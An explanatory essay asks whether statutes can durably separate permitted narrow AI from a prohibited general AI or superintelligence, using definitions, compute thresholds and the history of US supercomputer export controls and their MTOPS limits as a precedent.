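# Can law durably separate permitted narrow AI from prohibited general AI?

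## What the law would have to distinguish, and three tests for the line

Artificial intelligence (AI) loosely refers to computer systems that do things people would need intelligence to do. Some of these systems do a single task. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, and other models forecast the weather. Chatbots built on large language models use one underlying model to write software, translate, tutor and draft contracts. Several bills and draft treaties would ban the most powerful general-purpose systems and leave single-purpose ones legal.

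Suppose a legislature wants to allow protein models and weather-forecasting models but forbid AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Naming what is forbidden is easier than finding wording that lets an engineer determine, before spending a year and a fortune on a system, whether building it is a crime, and that leads an inspector to the same answer.

Legislators have struggled even with the easier job of defining AI at all. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 law review article, Weitzel reviewed one hundred legal definitions from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used wording broad enough to cover a dollar-store calculator, and another third had no definition. American drafters also have less room for error now. Until the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, federal courts deferred to agencies' reasonable readings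 of unclear statutes. In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislators, Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026) conclude that Congress now has to get its definitions right in the statute.

### Narrow does not mean weak

Three terms recur in the proposals. *Narrow AI* can do one task or a small family of related tasks. *General AI* can do a wide range of unrelated cognitive tasks, though laws and proposals differ on how wide the range must be and how well the system must perform. *Superintelligence* exceeds human cognitive performance in most or all domains, and the proposed bans usually apply to it.

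These look like three rungs of one ladder, but they aren't. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind, separate two scales: performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how many kinds of task it can do that well. Part of their grid looks like this, with the placements they made in 2023:

| Performance | Narrow | General |
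|---|---|---|
| Better than every human | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | Superintelligence (none yet) |
| At least 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| At least 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers, toxicity detectors | None yet |
| Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |

Today's chatbots are far stronger than the ones in the bottom right cell, but the top left cell is the one that matters for a statute. No human can beat the chess program Stockfish, but it can do nothing except play chess. A ban based only on superhuman performance would outlaw Stockfish and AlphaFold, while one based only on generality would outlaw ordinary office chatbots. Drafters therefore need to use both scales, and neither has defined thresholds.

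On generality, Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count, what share of them a system must master, and whether some, such as learning a new skill, are compulsory. They also use only two categories, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this two-way split in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and proposed five degrees of generality, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes. Even *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues for prohibition, has several steps between narrow AI and superintelligence, so a statute would have to choose where among them to draw the line. It lists general-purpose AI that competes with the average person, then with experts, and then "full" AGI (artificial general intelligence, the industry's usual name for general AI at about human level), which does roughly all human intellectual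 work at expert level or better.

Performance is also hard to define, because the result depends on which humans the system is compared with. Morris and colleagues compare it with adults who already have the skill in question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. An AI system could easily draft contracts better than the typical high-school graduate but worse than the typical contract lawyer, so the two standards would put it on different sides of a legal line. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, uses a third standard, most economically valuable work, and describes AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold.

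*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) offers the definition that looks most usable by a court. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems on ten components of cognition, each worth 10%. Only a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories. A statute that used this threshold would permit a system with full marks on nine components and zero on the tenth, which would not reassure supporters of the ban. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes most published definitions of AGI as inconsistent, infeasible or impossible to measure.

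### Counting arithmetic

Because capability is hard to pin down, many rules are based on the amount of arithmetic used in training instead. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. *Training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of the hardware rather than this total.

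The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much. Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips (10^4), each able to do 10^15 operations a second. Together they do 10^19 a second. To reach 10^25 operations they need 10^25 ÷ 10^19 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. To reach 10^26 they need about 116 days. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so a real run would take longer. A cap on speed doesn't cap the total, because a company with a tenth of the chips can reach the same total by running them ten times as long.

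### Five ways to draw the line

The most familiar approach is to forbid an outcome, whatever technology produces it. If creating a fake intimate image of a real person is an offence, it doesn't matter which software was used. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, think regulators should generally target uses and consequences. But they make an exception for catastrophic harms, including loss of control over advanced AI, where a penalty afterwards comes too late. That exception covers most of what supporters of a ban fear.

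Legislators can also prohibit a *capability*. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's 2026 summary of a proposed US ban, describes a prohibition on AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Of the five options, this is the closest to what people worry about, but it is also the one that faces every difficulty about yardsticks and task lists.

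A line based on *input* avoids those difficulties by measuring what goes into a system. California's S.B. 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered models that used more than 10^26 FLOP in training and cost more than $100 million to train. A developer can estimate both figures before training starts.

The law could also draw the line by *intended purpose*. The European Union's AI Act puts heavier duties on an AI system if its maker intends it as a safety component of, say, an elevator. This test suits narrow AI well, since AlphaFold's developers built it to predict protein shapes and could declare that purpose. The maker of a general model has no particular purpose to declare, and Wang and colleagues point out that many of its eventual uses are hard or impossible to foresee.

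Finally, a law can forbid a *design feature*, meaning a particular way of building a system. European lawmakers did this with genetically modified crops by targeting recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers switched to chemicals and radiation, which change a plant's genes at random. The resulting crops were still commercially useful but fell outside the law, and according to Wang and colleagues they may be as risky as the crops it covers, or riskier. AI developers could likewise evade a statute that named a technique by switching to another one. About one in six of the policies in Weitzel's survey name a technique, such as neural networks or statistical modelling.

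### Proxies, rules and standards

Training compute is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of what lawmakers care about. The *threshold* is the value at which a legal duty or prohibition begins. Proxies are attractive because they can be measured, but they track the real concern only indirectly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself an imperfect proxy for risk. The paper accepts compute as a useful metric for regulators to build on, but argues that it should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. A ban with a compute threshold would use it for more or less that purpose.

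Lawyers call a rule *over-inclusive* if it covers cases that its aim gives no reason to regulate, and *under-inclusive* if it leaves out cases it should cover. A single compute threshold can be both. In an example from Wang and colleagues, it covers harmless climate models, which need a lot of computing, and misses misinformation bots, which need little. The two errors aren't equally harmful, and Weitzel suggests that drafters decide deliberately which way to err. For those who want a ban, missing one superintelligence is far worse than forbidding some harmless weather models, so they have reason to prefer an over-inclusive rule.

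Lawmakers would also have to decide how exact the wording should be. "Drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour" is a *rule*; "drive at a reasonable speed" is a *standard*. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which calls standards "principles", argues that specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier for regulators to enforce, but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. The wording can fall anywhere between the two, and for the most capable AI systems the paper recommends starting mostly with principles and moving towards rules as regulators learn.

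Their advice, though, concerns safety duties, where a regulator and a company can argue over how much care is enough. It fits poorly with a prohibition backed by prison terms, which Sanders and Casar propose setting at up to twenty years. American courts can strike down a law for vagueness, as Schuett (2019) explains in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*. Under the Supreme Court's 1926 test, a statute is too vague if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning". European Union law has a similar principle of legal certainty. A ban therefore has to rely more on precise rules than most AI regulation does, and precise rules become outdated fastest.

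### Three tests

Schuett draws on EU and American law to set out six requirements for a legal definition. It must not cover too much or too little, and must be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. These requirements reduce to three tests for a line between permitted and prohibited AI.

1. *Definable*: two competent readers of the rule would classify the same system the same way before anyone builds it. To apply the test, imagine giving both of them the text of the rule and the developer's plans, and ask where they would disagree.
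2. *Verifiable*: an outsider with realistic access can check on which side of the line a system falls. Realistic access means what an inspector or a rival government could actually get, which is usually less than what the developer has.
3. *Stable*: some years later the line still separates what its authors meant it to separate, or else somebody has the power to revise it and does so fast enough.

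The words "before anyone builds it" make the first test deliberately strict, because the proposed bans cover development as well as use. The test is hard to meet with wording based on capabilities, because a capability evaluation, a set of tests meant to show what an AI model can do, needs a model to test.

Verification is hard even once the system exists. Burnell and colleagues judge existing benchmarks insufficient for measuring AI's cognitive abilities reliably. They also note that a model's measured intelligence depends on the tools and software around it, much as a person with a calculator seems better at arithmetic. An inspector who tests the bare model may therefore approve a system that becomes illegal when a customer connects it to other programs. Legal lines based on inputs are also hard to verify, because developers may misreport. Weitzel notes that some observers suspected the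 Chinese company DeepSeek of understating its costs when it announced that it had trained a leading model for about $5.5 million.

On stability, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives pre-training compute as its example of a proxy that went wrong, and warns that a metric that works now may work less well in a year. It therefore defines "frontier" AI relative to the state of the art, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind it. This definition keeps up with progress automatically, which is useful for deciding whom to audit. It would suit a ban poorly, because a prohibited system could become legal without changing, once it was more than a year behind the newest systems.

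The tests are also in tension. When Schuett rated the existing definitions of AI, they failed on precision but passed on flexibility; some had lasted for decades. Weitzel finds the reverse for numerical thresholds, which give developers the clearest rule but are likely to become outdated. The older definitions don't deserve much credit for lasting, because wording too vague to settle a case contains little that can go out of date.

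### Why export controls are the nearest precedent

Export controls are a partial precedent. They restrict the sale abroad of *dual-use items*, meaning goods, programs and technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Officials had to allow exports of ordinary computers while restricting those that would help a rival design weapons, although the two differed mainly in speed. They used numerical thresholds and technical descriptions, which they revised over decades, leaving a record of which wordings remained workable. The comparison is limited in two ways. First, export controls restrict who may receive an item, not whether anyone may make it. If a badly placed line blocks a harmless sale, the exporter can apply for a licence and an official can approve that buyer. A flat prohibition offers no licences, so more depends on its wording. Second, a supercomputer has to be physically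 shipped, while anyone who holds a trained model can copy the file. Wang and colleagues observe that developers can trivially move models between jurisdictions, and that people anywhere can get openly published ones. If a government notices that its threshold is wrong, it can still stop the next shipment of machines, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

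## Supercomputer export thresholds, from the Cold War to 2002

For most of the Cold War, Western governments had little need to define a supercomputer, because nearly every computer sold to a communist country needed official approval. That was the case until the mid-1980s, according to *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart for the US Commerce and Defense Departments. The United States and its allies coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they set up in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology out of the Soviet bloc. Its members met in Paris, kept a common list of restricted goods and could block one another's exports.

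Personal computers ended that arrangement. During the 1980s, factories in many countries made millions of them, too many for any customs service to track. In January 1985 the Commerce Department freed a first group for export, including the IBM PC-XT. From then on, officials needed a line between ordinary computers and supercomputers. They eventually based it on computing speed and raised the threshold repeatedly during the 1990s.

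### From a list of names to a number

By 1984 Japanese companies were building supercomputers that competed with American ones, and the two governments agreed to coordinate their sales. For seven years they controlled a list of about ten named machines, adding new models that exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second. The US government never published the terms, and manufacturers came to regard its decisions as arbitrary. In June 1991 the two countries replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

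Within two years, that threshold covered workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers used, so the law treated their makers as supercomputer companies. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the firm's machines exceeded it. His officials proposed 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would go no higher than 1,500, which became the threshold in February 1994.

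CoCom dissolved the same year, partly because its members could no longer agree on which countries to target. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is much weaker. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, members tell one another about their sales and refusals, but each decides for itself what to export. No member can block another's export, so one country can sell what another has just refused to sell.

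### What an MTOPS measures

MTOPS is the unit of *composite theoretical performance*, a measure CoCom adopted in 1990. It is close to a count of floating-point operations per second, but according to Goodman and colleagues it also counts other kinds of operation and adjusts for word length, the number of binary digits a machine handles at once. This let officials rate a cheap desktop and a supercomputer on the same scale.

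Manufacturers could calculate a machine's rating without running it. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), published several reports on these rules under the title *Export Controls*, and the 1999 report includes a table of manufacturers' estimates that shows how the calculation worked. A Pentium III processor running at 550 megahertz, or 550 million clock ticks a second, rated 1,283 MTOPS. At 733 megahertz it rated 1,710, and at 750 it rated 1,750. All three ratings work out to about 2.33 operations per tick. Two of the 550-megahertz chips rated 2,383, four rated 4,584 and eight rated 8,983, so each chip after the first added about 1,100, or 86% of the first chip's rating.

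This is why the rule does so well on the first test, definability. Two engineers with the same data sheet would get the same number, even before anyone had built the machine. Several of the processors in GAO's table weren't due on the market for another nine months or more.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) cautions that a higher composite theoretical performance rating means more raw speed in principle, but "not the actual performance of a given machine for a given application". Processors spend time waiting for data from memory and, when they share a problem, for each other. The rating ignored both delays, so two machines with the same MTOPS could take quite different times over the same job. For some military work, speed was the wrong thing to measure. Command-and-control systems depend heavily on communication between computers, which, as Goodman and colleagues noted, the rating does not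 capture.

### Four tiers of countries

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted the world into four tiers and gave each its own limit. Officials placed countries by looking at things like their weapons programmes, their own export controls and their relations with the United States. GAO set out the result:

| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence (1996) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan and Canada | Never |
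| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, above 7,000 for civilian ones |
| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Virtual embargo |

Licensing fell almost immediately. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997, while the number of these computers exported rose from 301 to 3,330. GAO cautioned against attributing all of this change to the new rules, and the minimum speed for counting a computer as high-performance also changed during the period. Still, by GAO's figures, almost 96% of exports over two years left without an individual licence.

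The tier 3 rule now had two parts, and only the performance threshold was definable. An exporter could read a computer's MTOPS off a data sheet, but had to judge whether the buyer was "military". In China, that was often guesswork because many state-owned companies had close ties to the army. Some government and industry officials told GAO that computer companies lacked the information to tell military buyers from civilian ones, and some of that information was available only to the US government.

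The guesses proved embarrassingly wrong. *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), the record of a Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing, describes how Congress learned that the Russian and Chinese nuclear weapons complexes had obtained American machines after the 1996 change. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty over exports to Russia and paid an $8.5 million fine. After two years of negotiation, Russia agreed to move its computers out of the weapons laboratory to a new commercial computing centre in the same town.

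In November 1997 Congress returned part of the screening to the government through the defence authorization act for fiscal 1998. The act required exporters to tell the Commerce Department before selling any machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Officials from four departments then had ten days to object, and if any did, the exporter had to apply for a licence.

### Checking machines after shipment

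The act also ordered a *post-shipment verification* for every such machine. An American official would go to the address on the paperwork and check whether the computer was there. This could catch a buyer who had moved the machine, but the official couldn't tell by looking at it whether the buyer was using it to model the weather or a nuclear warhead.

Scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories told GAO that a user could easily hide what a computer was doing. Experts could have found out by going through the machine's internal data, but that would have been expensive and intrusive. The officials who made the visits had no computer-specific training.

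Inspectors also had trouble getting access to the computers. China allowed no visits until June 1998, and the agreement it then signed put substantial limits on them, according to the House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, part of a 1999 congressional investigation of technology transfers to China. The committee estimated that China might have received 603 American high-performance computers since 1996. Another part of the investigation, *Concerns Over High Performance Computer*, counted a single end-use check there. By January 2002 the backlog of checks in China had passed 700, though McLoughlin and Fergusson note that some were for computers that had since become too slow to need controlling. Friendly governments also guarded their sovereignty, and Britain, France and Germany did their own inspections and sent the results to the United States.

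A licence could impose stricter checks by requiring the exporter or the buyer to limit access to the computer, keep logs for inspection, accept visits at short notice or allow remote monitoring. But Commerce officials told GAO in 1998 that they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They regarded these checks as ultimately the exporter's responsibility. The failure was therefore not purely technical, because nobody had seriously tried them.

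On the second test, the answer depends on what the inspector has to verify. Anyone could check a machine's rated speed, and an inspector could confirm its location if the host government agreed, but in practice no outsider could confirm what it was used for. The same chips can train a protein model or a general chatbot, so a law that let companies own the chips but restricted what they trained on them would depend on verifying use, which the supercomputer inspectors never managed.

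### The thresholds, 1991 to 2002

The table below shows how the limits rose for the tier that included China and Russia. The first two rows predate the tiers and give the general definition of a supercomputer.

| Announced | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
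| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Some of the increases took effect months after the announcement because the 1997 act required the President to wait while Congress considered them. In 2000 the administration also dropped separate limits for military and civilian buyers.

The export limit rose from 2,000 MTOPS in January 1996 to 190,000 in January 2002, a 95-fold increase, or one doubling about every 11 months. Measured from the 1996 civilian limit of 7,000, the doubling time was about 15 months. Neither average describes the period well, because the limits didn't change for three and a half years, and then the civilian limit rose 27-fold in about two and a half years, doubling roughly every six months.

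Officials felt they had to keep raising the thresholds because ordinary computers kept passing them. A 1998 personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II rated 408 MTOPS, more than twice the supercomputer threshold of 1991. By 2004, McLoughlin and Fergusson report, most new desktops rated between 6,000 and 12,000. Under the 1996 rules, all of these desktops would have needed a licence for export to a military buyer in China, and many would have needed one for export to a civilian buyer there.

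The odd-looking figures in the table come largely from Intel's product plans, because officials were setting the limits just above what they expected the computer industry to sell next. In October 1999 manufacturers expected a computer with four of the next year's Pentium chips to rate 6,250 MTOPS, and one with eight to rate 12,251. The administration had just announced limits of 6,500 and 12,300. The 190,000 figure matched a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

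### A floor and a ceiling

Goodman and colleagues had proposed a more principled way to choose the threshold. Their method assumed that some important security problems require high-performance computers, that some hostile countries are capable of using the computers for those problems, and that the computers have features that make control possible. If either of the first two assumptions is false, there is no reason for a threshold, and if the third is false, there is no way to enforce one.

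They then looked for a range of thresholds that satisfied all three. The *lower bound of controllability* was the speed below which governments could no longer keep track of machines. To estimate it, they considered a computer's power, size, the price of a basic model, how easily an owner could upgrade it, how many had been sold, and through whom. They estimated that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, because by then the first owners were replacing their machines and the vendors no longer knew where the old ones went. This put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995.

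Military need set the top of the range. The study looked for the slowest machines above the floor that could run important military applications, because a higher threshold would let everyone buy machines capable of running them. It found a group of research and development applications starting at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational ones, such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000. So in 1995 a threshold between roughly 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS made sense.

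They didn't expect it to make sense for long. They forecast that the floor would reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, overtaking both groups of applications, and they asked for a new review at least every twelve months. The administration set its civilian limit at 7,000, the top of the range, and left it there until 1999.

GAO found that the study had no empirical evidence for its claim that machines at these speeds were uncontrollable, and that it made no attempt to work out what controlling them would cost. Some of the criteria were very loose. For example, the number of units at which tracking became difficult could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand. The study also covered only American military uses, because the government had no systematic data on anyone else's. Officials couldn't explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 when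 their own study put the floor at least twice that high.

A deeper problem with the ceiling is that military uses don't begin at any particular speed. In a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Homer asked again whether the premises held and what range of thresholds would satisfy them. They list applications from aircraft design at 4,000 MTOPS to sonar processing above 120,000. Slower computers had military uses too. In an often-repeated example, engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, less than half of what a Chinese military laboratory could buy without a licence in 1996. In July 1999, the White House concluded that there was no performance level below which computers lacked significant military use.

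Such lists also partly reflect budgets, because researchers use the fastest machine they can afford. The speed at which an application runs today is therefore a poor guide to the slowest speed at which it could run. Buyers' needs also differ, so one threshold can't fit them all. According to the House Select Committee, a country with plenty of nuclear test data could simulate its ageing advanced warheads with 400 to 10,000 MTOPS, while a country without test data would need more than a million. Training compute has a similar weakness as a proxy, because what a developer can do with a given amount depends on the data and methods it already has.

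### "Widely available" and "uncontrollable"

The 1997 act let the President raise the threshold but required a written report to Congress justifying each increase. The report had to cover whether other countries could supply computers at the new speed, what military uses such computers had, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO reviewed the reports and made nearly the same complaints each time.

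The July 1999 report covered the first two subjects, but instead of the third it discussed how much American security depended on a healthy computer industry. Its main argument was that machines below the new limits had become so "widely available" that they were "uncontrollable". GAO pointed out that no law or regulation defined either term, and that the administration hadn't explained how it applied them.

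GAO asked the Commerce Department to define both terms, and the department replied that they required judgment. The eight-processor computers behind the 12,300 limit show how much room that left for interpretation. Intel-based models had gone on sale only that summer. The Defense Department spoke of production in the millions, but an industry forecast that the department itself had used put sales of eight-processor machines in 2000 below 200,000. Customers who wanted to add processors had to go back to the manufacturer. The foreign suppliers that the White House mentioned were in Germany and Japan, which had their own export controls. In 1998, according to a companion volume of GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), no American exporter had reported losing a sale in a tier 3 country to a foreign competitor.

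The jump to 190,000 MTOPS had the weakest justification. The administration told Congress that ten companies would be selling 32-processor Itanium servers by early 2002. *Export Controls* (GAO, 2002) found that only one of them, Unisys, was making any. The prediction had come from the industry, whose lobby group had asked for the higher limit, and the Commerce Department said it lacked the resources for a formal study of foreign supply. Demand was also small. In 2001 exporters applied for only 16 licences for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the department approved all but one. Meanwhile, the Wassenaar members still had a common control level of 28,000 MTOPS, and some complained that the United States had moved alone.

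The State Department accepted several of these criticisms but thought they missed the point. In its view, fast computing was beyond control whether or not a particular server was already on sale, because buyers could link cheap machines together. This put GAO in an awkward position, since it had called the control system ineffective for the same reason in its December 2000 report. GAO also never claimed to know the right threshold. Its official Harold Johnson told the Senate in 1998 that the auditors had examined only how the administration made its decision. On that narrower question GAO was clearly right, because the administration's market forecasts were early and its security analysis was thin. Still, the desktops of 2004 suggest that the administration was roughly right about where computing was heading.

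### Keeping the line in place

The supercomputer threshold did worst on stability. The number was easy to change, and presidents changed it seven times between 1994 and 2002. After 1999 they raised it fast enough to keep it above the mass market, but each increase gave up some of the control the threshold was meant to provide. In Senate testimony titled *Export Controls*, Johnson (2000) pointed out that the Stanford authors had wanted strict control of certain weapons research applications at or above 20,000 MTOPS. That February, the administration had raised the civilian limit for Russia and China to 20,000. By 2002, machines at or below the new limit of 190,000 could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs, so the threshold no longer separated militarily important computing from the rest.

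This outcome was tolerable for export controls because their aim was to preserve a lead. As Johnson told the senators, the threat from any one export depends on how well the United States can respond to it, so a country that stays ahead can accept the release of last year's machines. A ban on superintelligence is different because a forbidden capability would be just as dangerous if it became widely available, and raising the threshold to legalize it would defeat the purpose of the ban.

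Congress had written MTOPS into the 1997 act, so a President could raise the limit but needed new legislation to change the unit of measurement. In January 2001 Clinton said he supported ending the computer controls altogether, since no meaningful standard was left to base them on, but he kept them because the act required it. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing those provisions.

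## How commodity hardware undid the supercomputer threshold

By the time the House voted in 2003 to keep the MTOPS rules, a buyer in China or India could get supercomputer performance without breaking them. The rules rated each machine separately, so the buyer could legally order a hundred machines below the limit and wire them together after delivery.

### Making one fast computer out of many slow ones

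Early computers carried out one operation after another. *Parallel processing* splits a job so that several processors can work on it at once. McLoughlin and Fergusson trace military experiments with linked computers back to the 1960s. In a weather forecast, for example, the program divides the atmosphere into blocks and gives each computer one block. Each computer works out the wind, pressure and temperature in its block a few minutes ahead. Because air moves between blocks, each computer then sends the values at the edges of its block to the computers handling the neighbouring blocks, and they all start on the next few minutes.

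Splitting work among computers saves less time the longer they take to exchange data. Suppose one computer needs 100 seconds for each step. A hundred computers sharing the work need one second, plus the time for the exchange. If the exchange takes a quarter of a second, a step takes 1.25 seconds and the group is 80 times as fast as one machine. If it takes four seconds, a step takes five seconds and the group is only 20 times as fast.

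During the 1990s the equipment for this became ordinary. In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, working at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, linked sixteen PC processors through Ethernet, the standard office network, and called the result Beowulf, a name still used for any cluster of mass-market computers built this way. Building one takes computers, a network switch, a free operating system such as Linux, and software that passes messages between the machines. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) draws on an analysis by Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, which found that clustering added only 10 to 30% to the cost of the computers. Programming a cluster was no different from programming most other parallel machines, and universities around the world taught the methods.

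Livermore estimated that clusters performed at best about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Clusters suited jobs that split into independent pieces, such as testing thousands of variations on a design, but struggled with *tightly coupled* problems, in which each part keeps needing results from the others. Government and industry specialists told GAO that some problems couldn't be split up, and that some battlefield applications needed answers faster than a cluster could practically give.

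Clusters also took a lot of labour to run. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that operating one was harder than building it. Supercomputer makers supplied software that scheduled hundreds of jobs and moved data between the machines, their disks and the archives. Without it, a cluster owner's staff had to do this by hand. Livermore's analysts pointed out that skilled labour was plentiful and cheap in India and China, so this was a smaller obstacle there.

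### GAO's verdict in December 2000

In May 1999 the Commerce Department's technical advisory committee, made up of industry and government experts, reported that clusters of off-the-shelf parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. The limit for a civilian buyer in China was then 7,000. Livermore confirmed the figure for clusters in February 2000. By December, when GAO published its study, the limit had risen to 28,000, still less than half of what clusters had reached.

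GAO printed photographs of two clusters, one at Clemson University in South Carolina and the other at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a tier 3 country. Another Indian facility was advertising its own workstation cluster design, although it was on the US government's list of foreign buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the House Select Committee found buyers in China already clustering smaller American machines. Livermore's analysts wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". GAO agreed and called the system of controlling individual machines ineffective.

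However, MTOPS ignored the time processors spend waiting for each other, which matters more in a cluster, so a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS would do less work on many problems than a single machine with the same rating. GAO's comparison shows that the limit had a large loophole, but not exactly how much military computing got through it.

In its 2000 reports to Congress, the White House described the trend toward clustering and cited it as evidence that fast computing was widely available, but never mentioned that clusters had already passed the new limits. The August report also covered only 22 of the 172 military applications that the government's own 1998 study had listed at or below 28,000 MTOPS. The Commerce and Defense Departments generally accepted what GAO said about clusters but rejected its call for a panel of experts, saying they were already studying the problem. When GAO asked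 for documents showing this, neither department produced any.

### Twelve ideas for repairing the rule

GAO collected twelve possible repairs, without assessing whether any of them would work. The Commerce Department's committee had examined the first three, which were all replacements for MTOPS:

- *Counting processors.* An exporter might need a licence for any computer with eight or more. This was simple, and officials wouldn't have to revise the number each time chips got faster. But a count predicted performance no better than MTOPS did, and computer experts couldn't agree on what a processor was.
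- *Measuring power.* Japan used a ratio of watts per MTOPS to the size of the computer's box for environmental purposes. Two equally fast computers in different boxes would get different ratings, so the committee rejected the idea.
- *Running a benchmark.* The candidate was Linpack, which times a computer while it solves a large set of linear equations. The result changes with the operating system, which the exporter may not know, and industry representatives warned that designers could get round any particular test.

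Three more proposals rated individual machines. Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, suggested tying the limit to sales, so that a company could export a model freely once it had sold perhaps 100 or 500 at home. A government official objected that this had nothing to do with national security. Some experts preferred to require a licence for any computer fast enough to make the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest computers. Others wanted to rate a computer by what its owner could upgrade it to. The existing rule counted a machine with four processor slots and one processor as a one-processor machine, although the buyer could fill the other slots later.

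All six would have failed against clusters because they measured a computer at the time of sale, and a cluster doesn't exist until the buyer assembles it.

Every cluster needs network equipment, so controlling it looked more promising, but companies around the world made switches and network cards and sold them cheaply. Industry representatives thought governments could control only some of the most specialized equipment. Software was similarly hard to control because anyone could download Linux, although governments already kept weapons software secret. Some officials hoped to make military software run only on approved machines, but research on that had barely started. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, however, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged in 2001 that existing software controls were more reliable than MTOPS. GAO's sources mainly doubted that anyone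 could control commercial software, so the two views are compatible if the Board meant specialized military software.

The government could also have attached a monitoring device to each exported computer. This would have required the buyer's cooperation, and a buyer left alone with the device could have tampered with it. Officials also said that remote monitoring couldn't reveal which application a computer was running, a problem inspectors had already faced on site.

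Two proposals more or less amounted to admitting that the limit had failed. One would have raised it to between 50,000 and 70,000 MTOPS to match what clusters could do. The other would have had the Pentagon plan countermeasures on the assumption that its adversaries had fast computers.

The remaining idea came from the Defense Department's supercomputing programme. It would have controlled computers by how fast data moved between processor and memory, a measure that separated specialized supercomputers from mass-market machines. Manufacturers sold only about 300 of these supercomputers a year, and the machines could solve problems that clusters couldn't. The proposal would have left clusters uncontrolled and restricted only the machines they couldn't replace. In 2006 the government did much the same using a different measure.

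### The Power Mac and the PlayStations

By August 1999, the threshold covered computers sold in ordinary shops. That month Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer rated above the 2,000 MTOPS limit. In a television advertisement, Apple showed it surrounded by tanks and said the US government had classified it as a weapon. In fact, the rule required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending one to a tier 3 country such as China. Apple also called Pentium PCs harmless in the advertisement, although a PC with two of the Pentium III chips then on sale exceeded the same limit. President Clinton had announced a month before the launch that the threshold would rise to 6,500 MTOPS, and the change took effect early in 2000.

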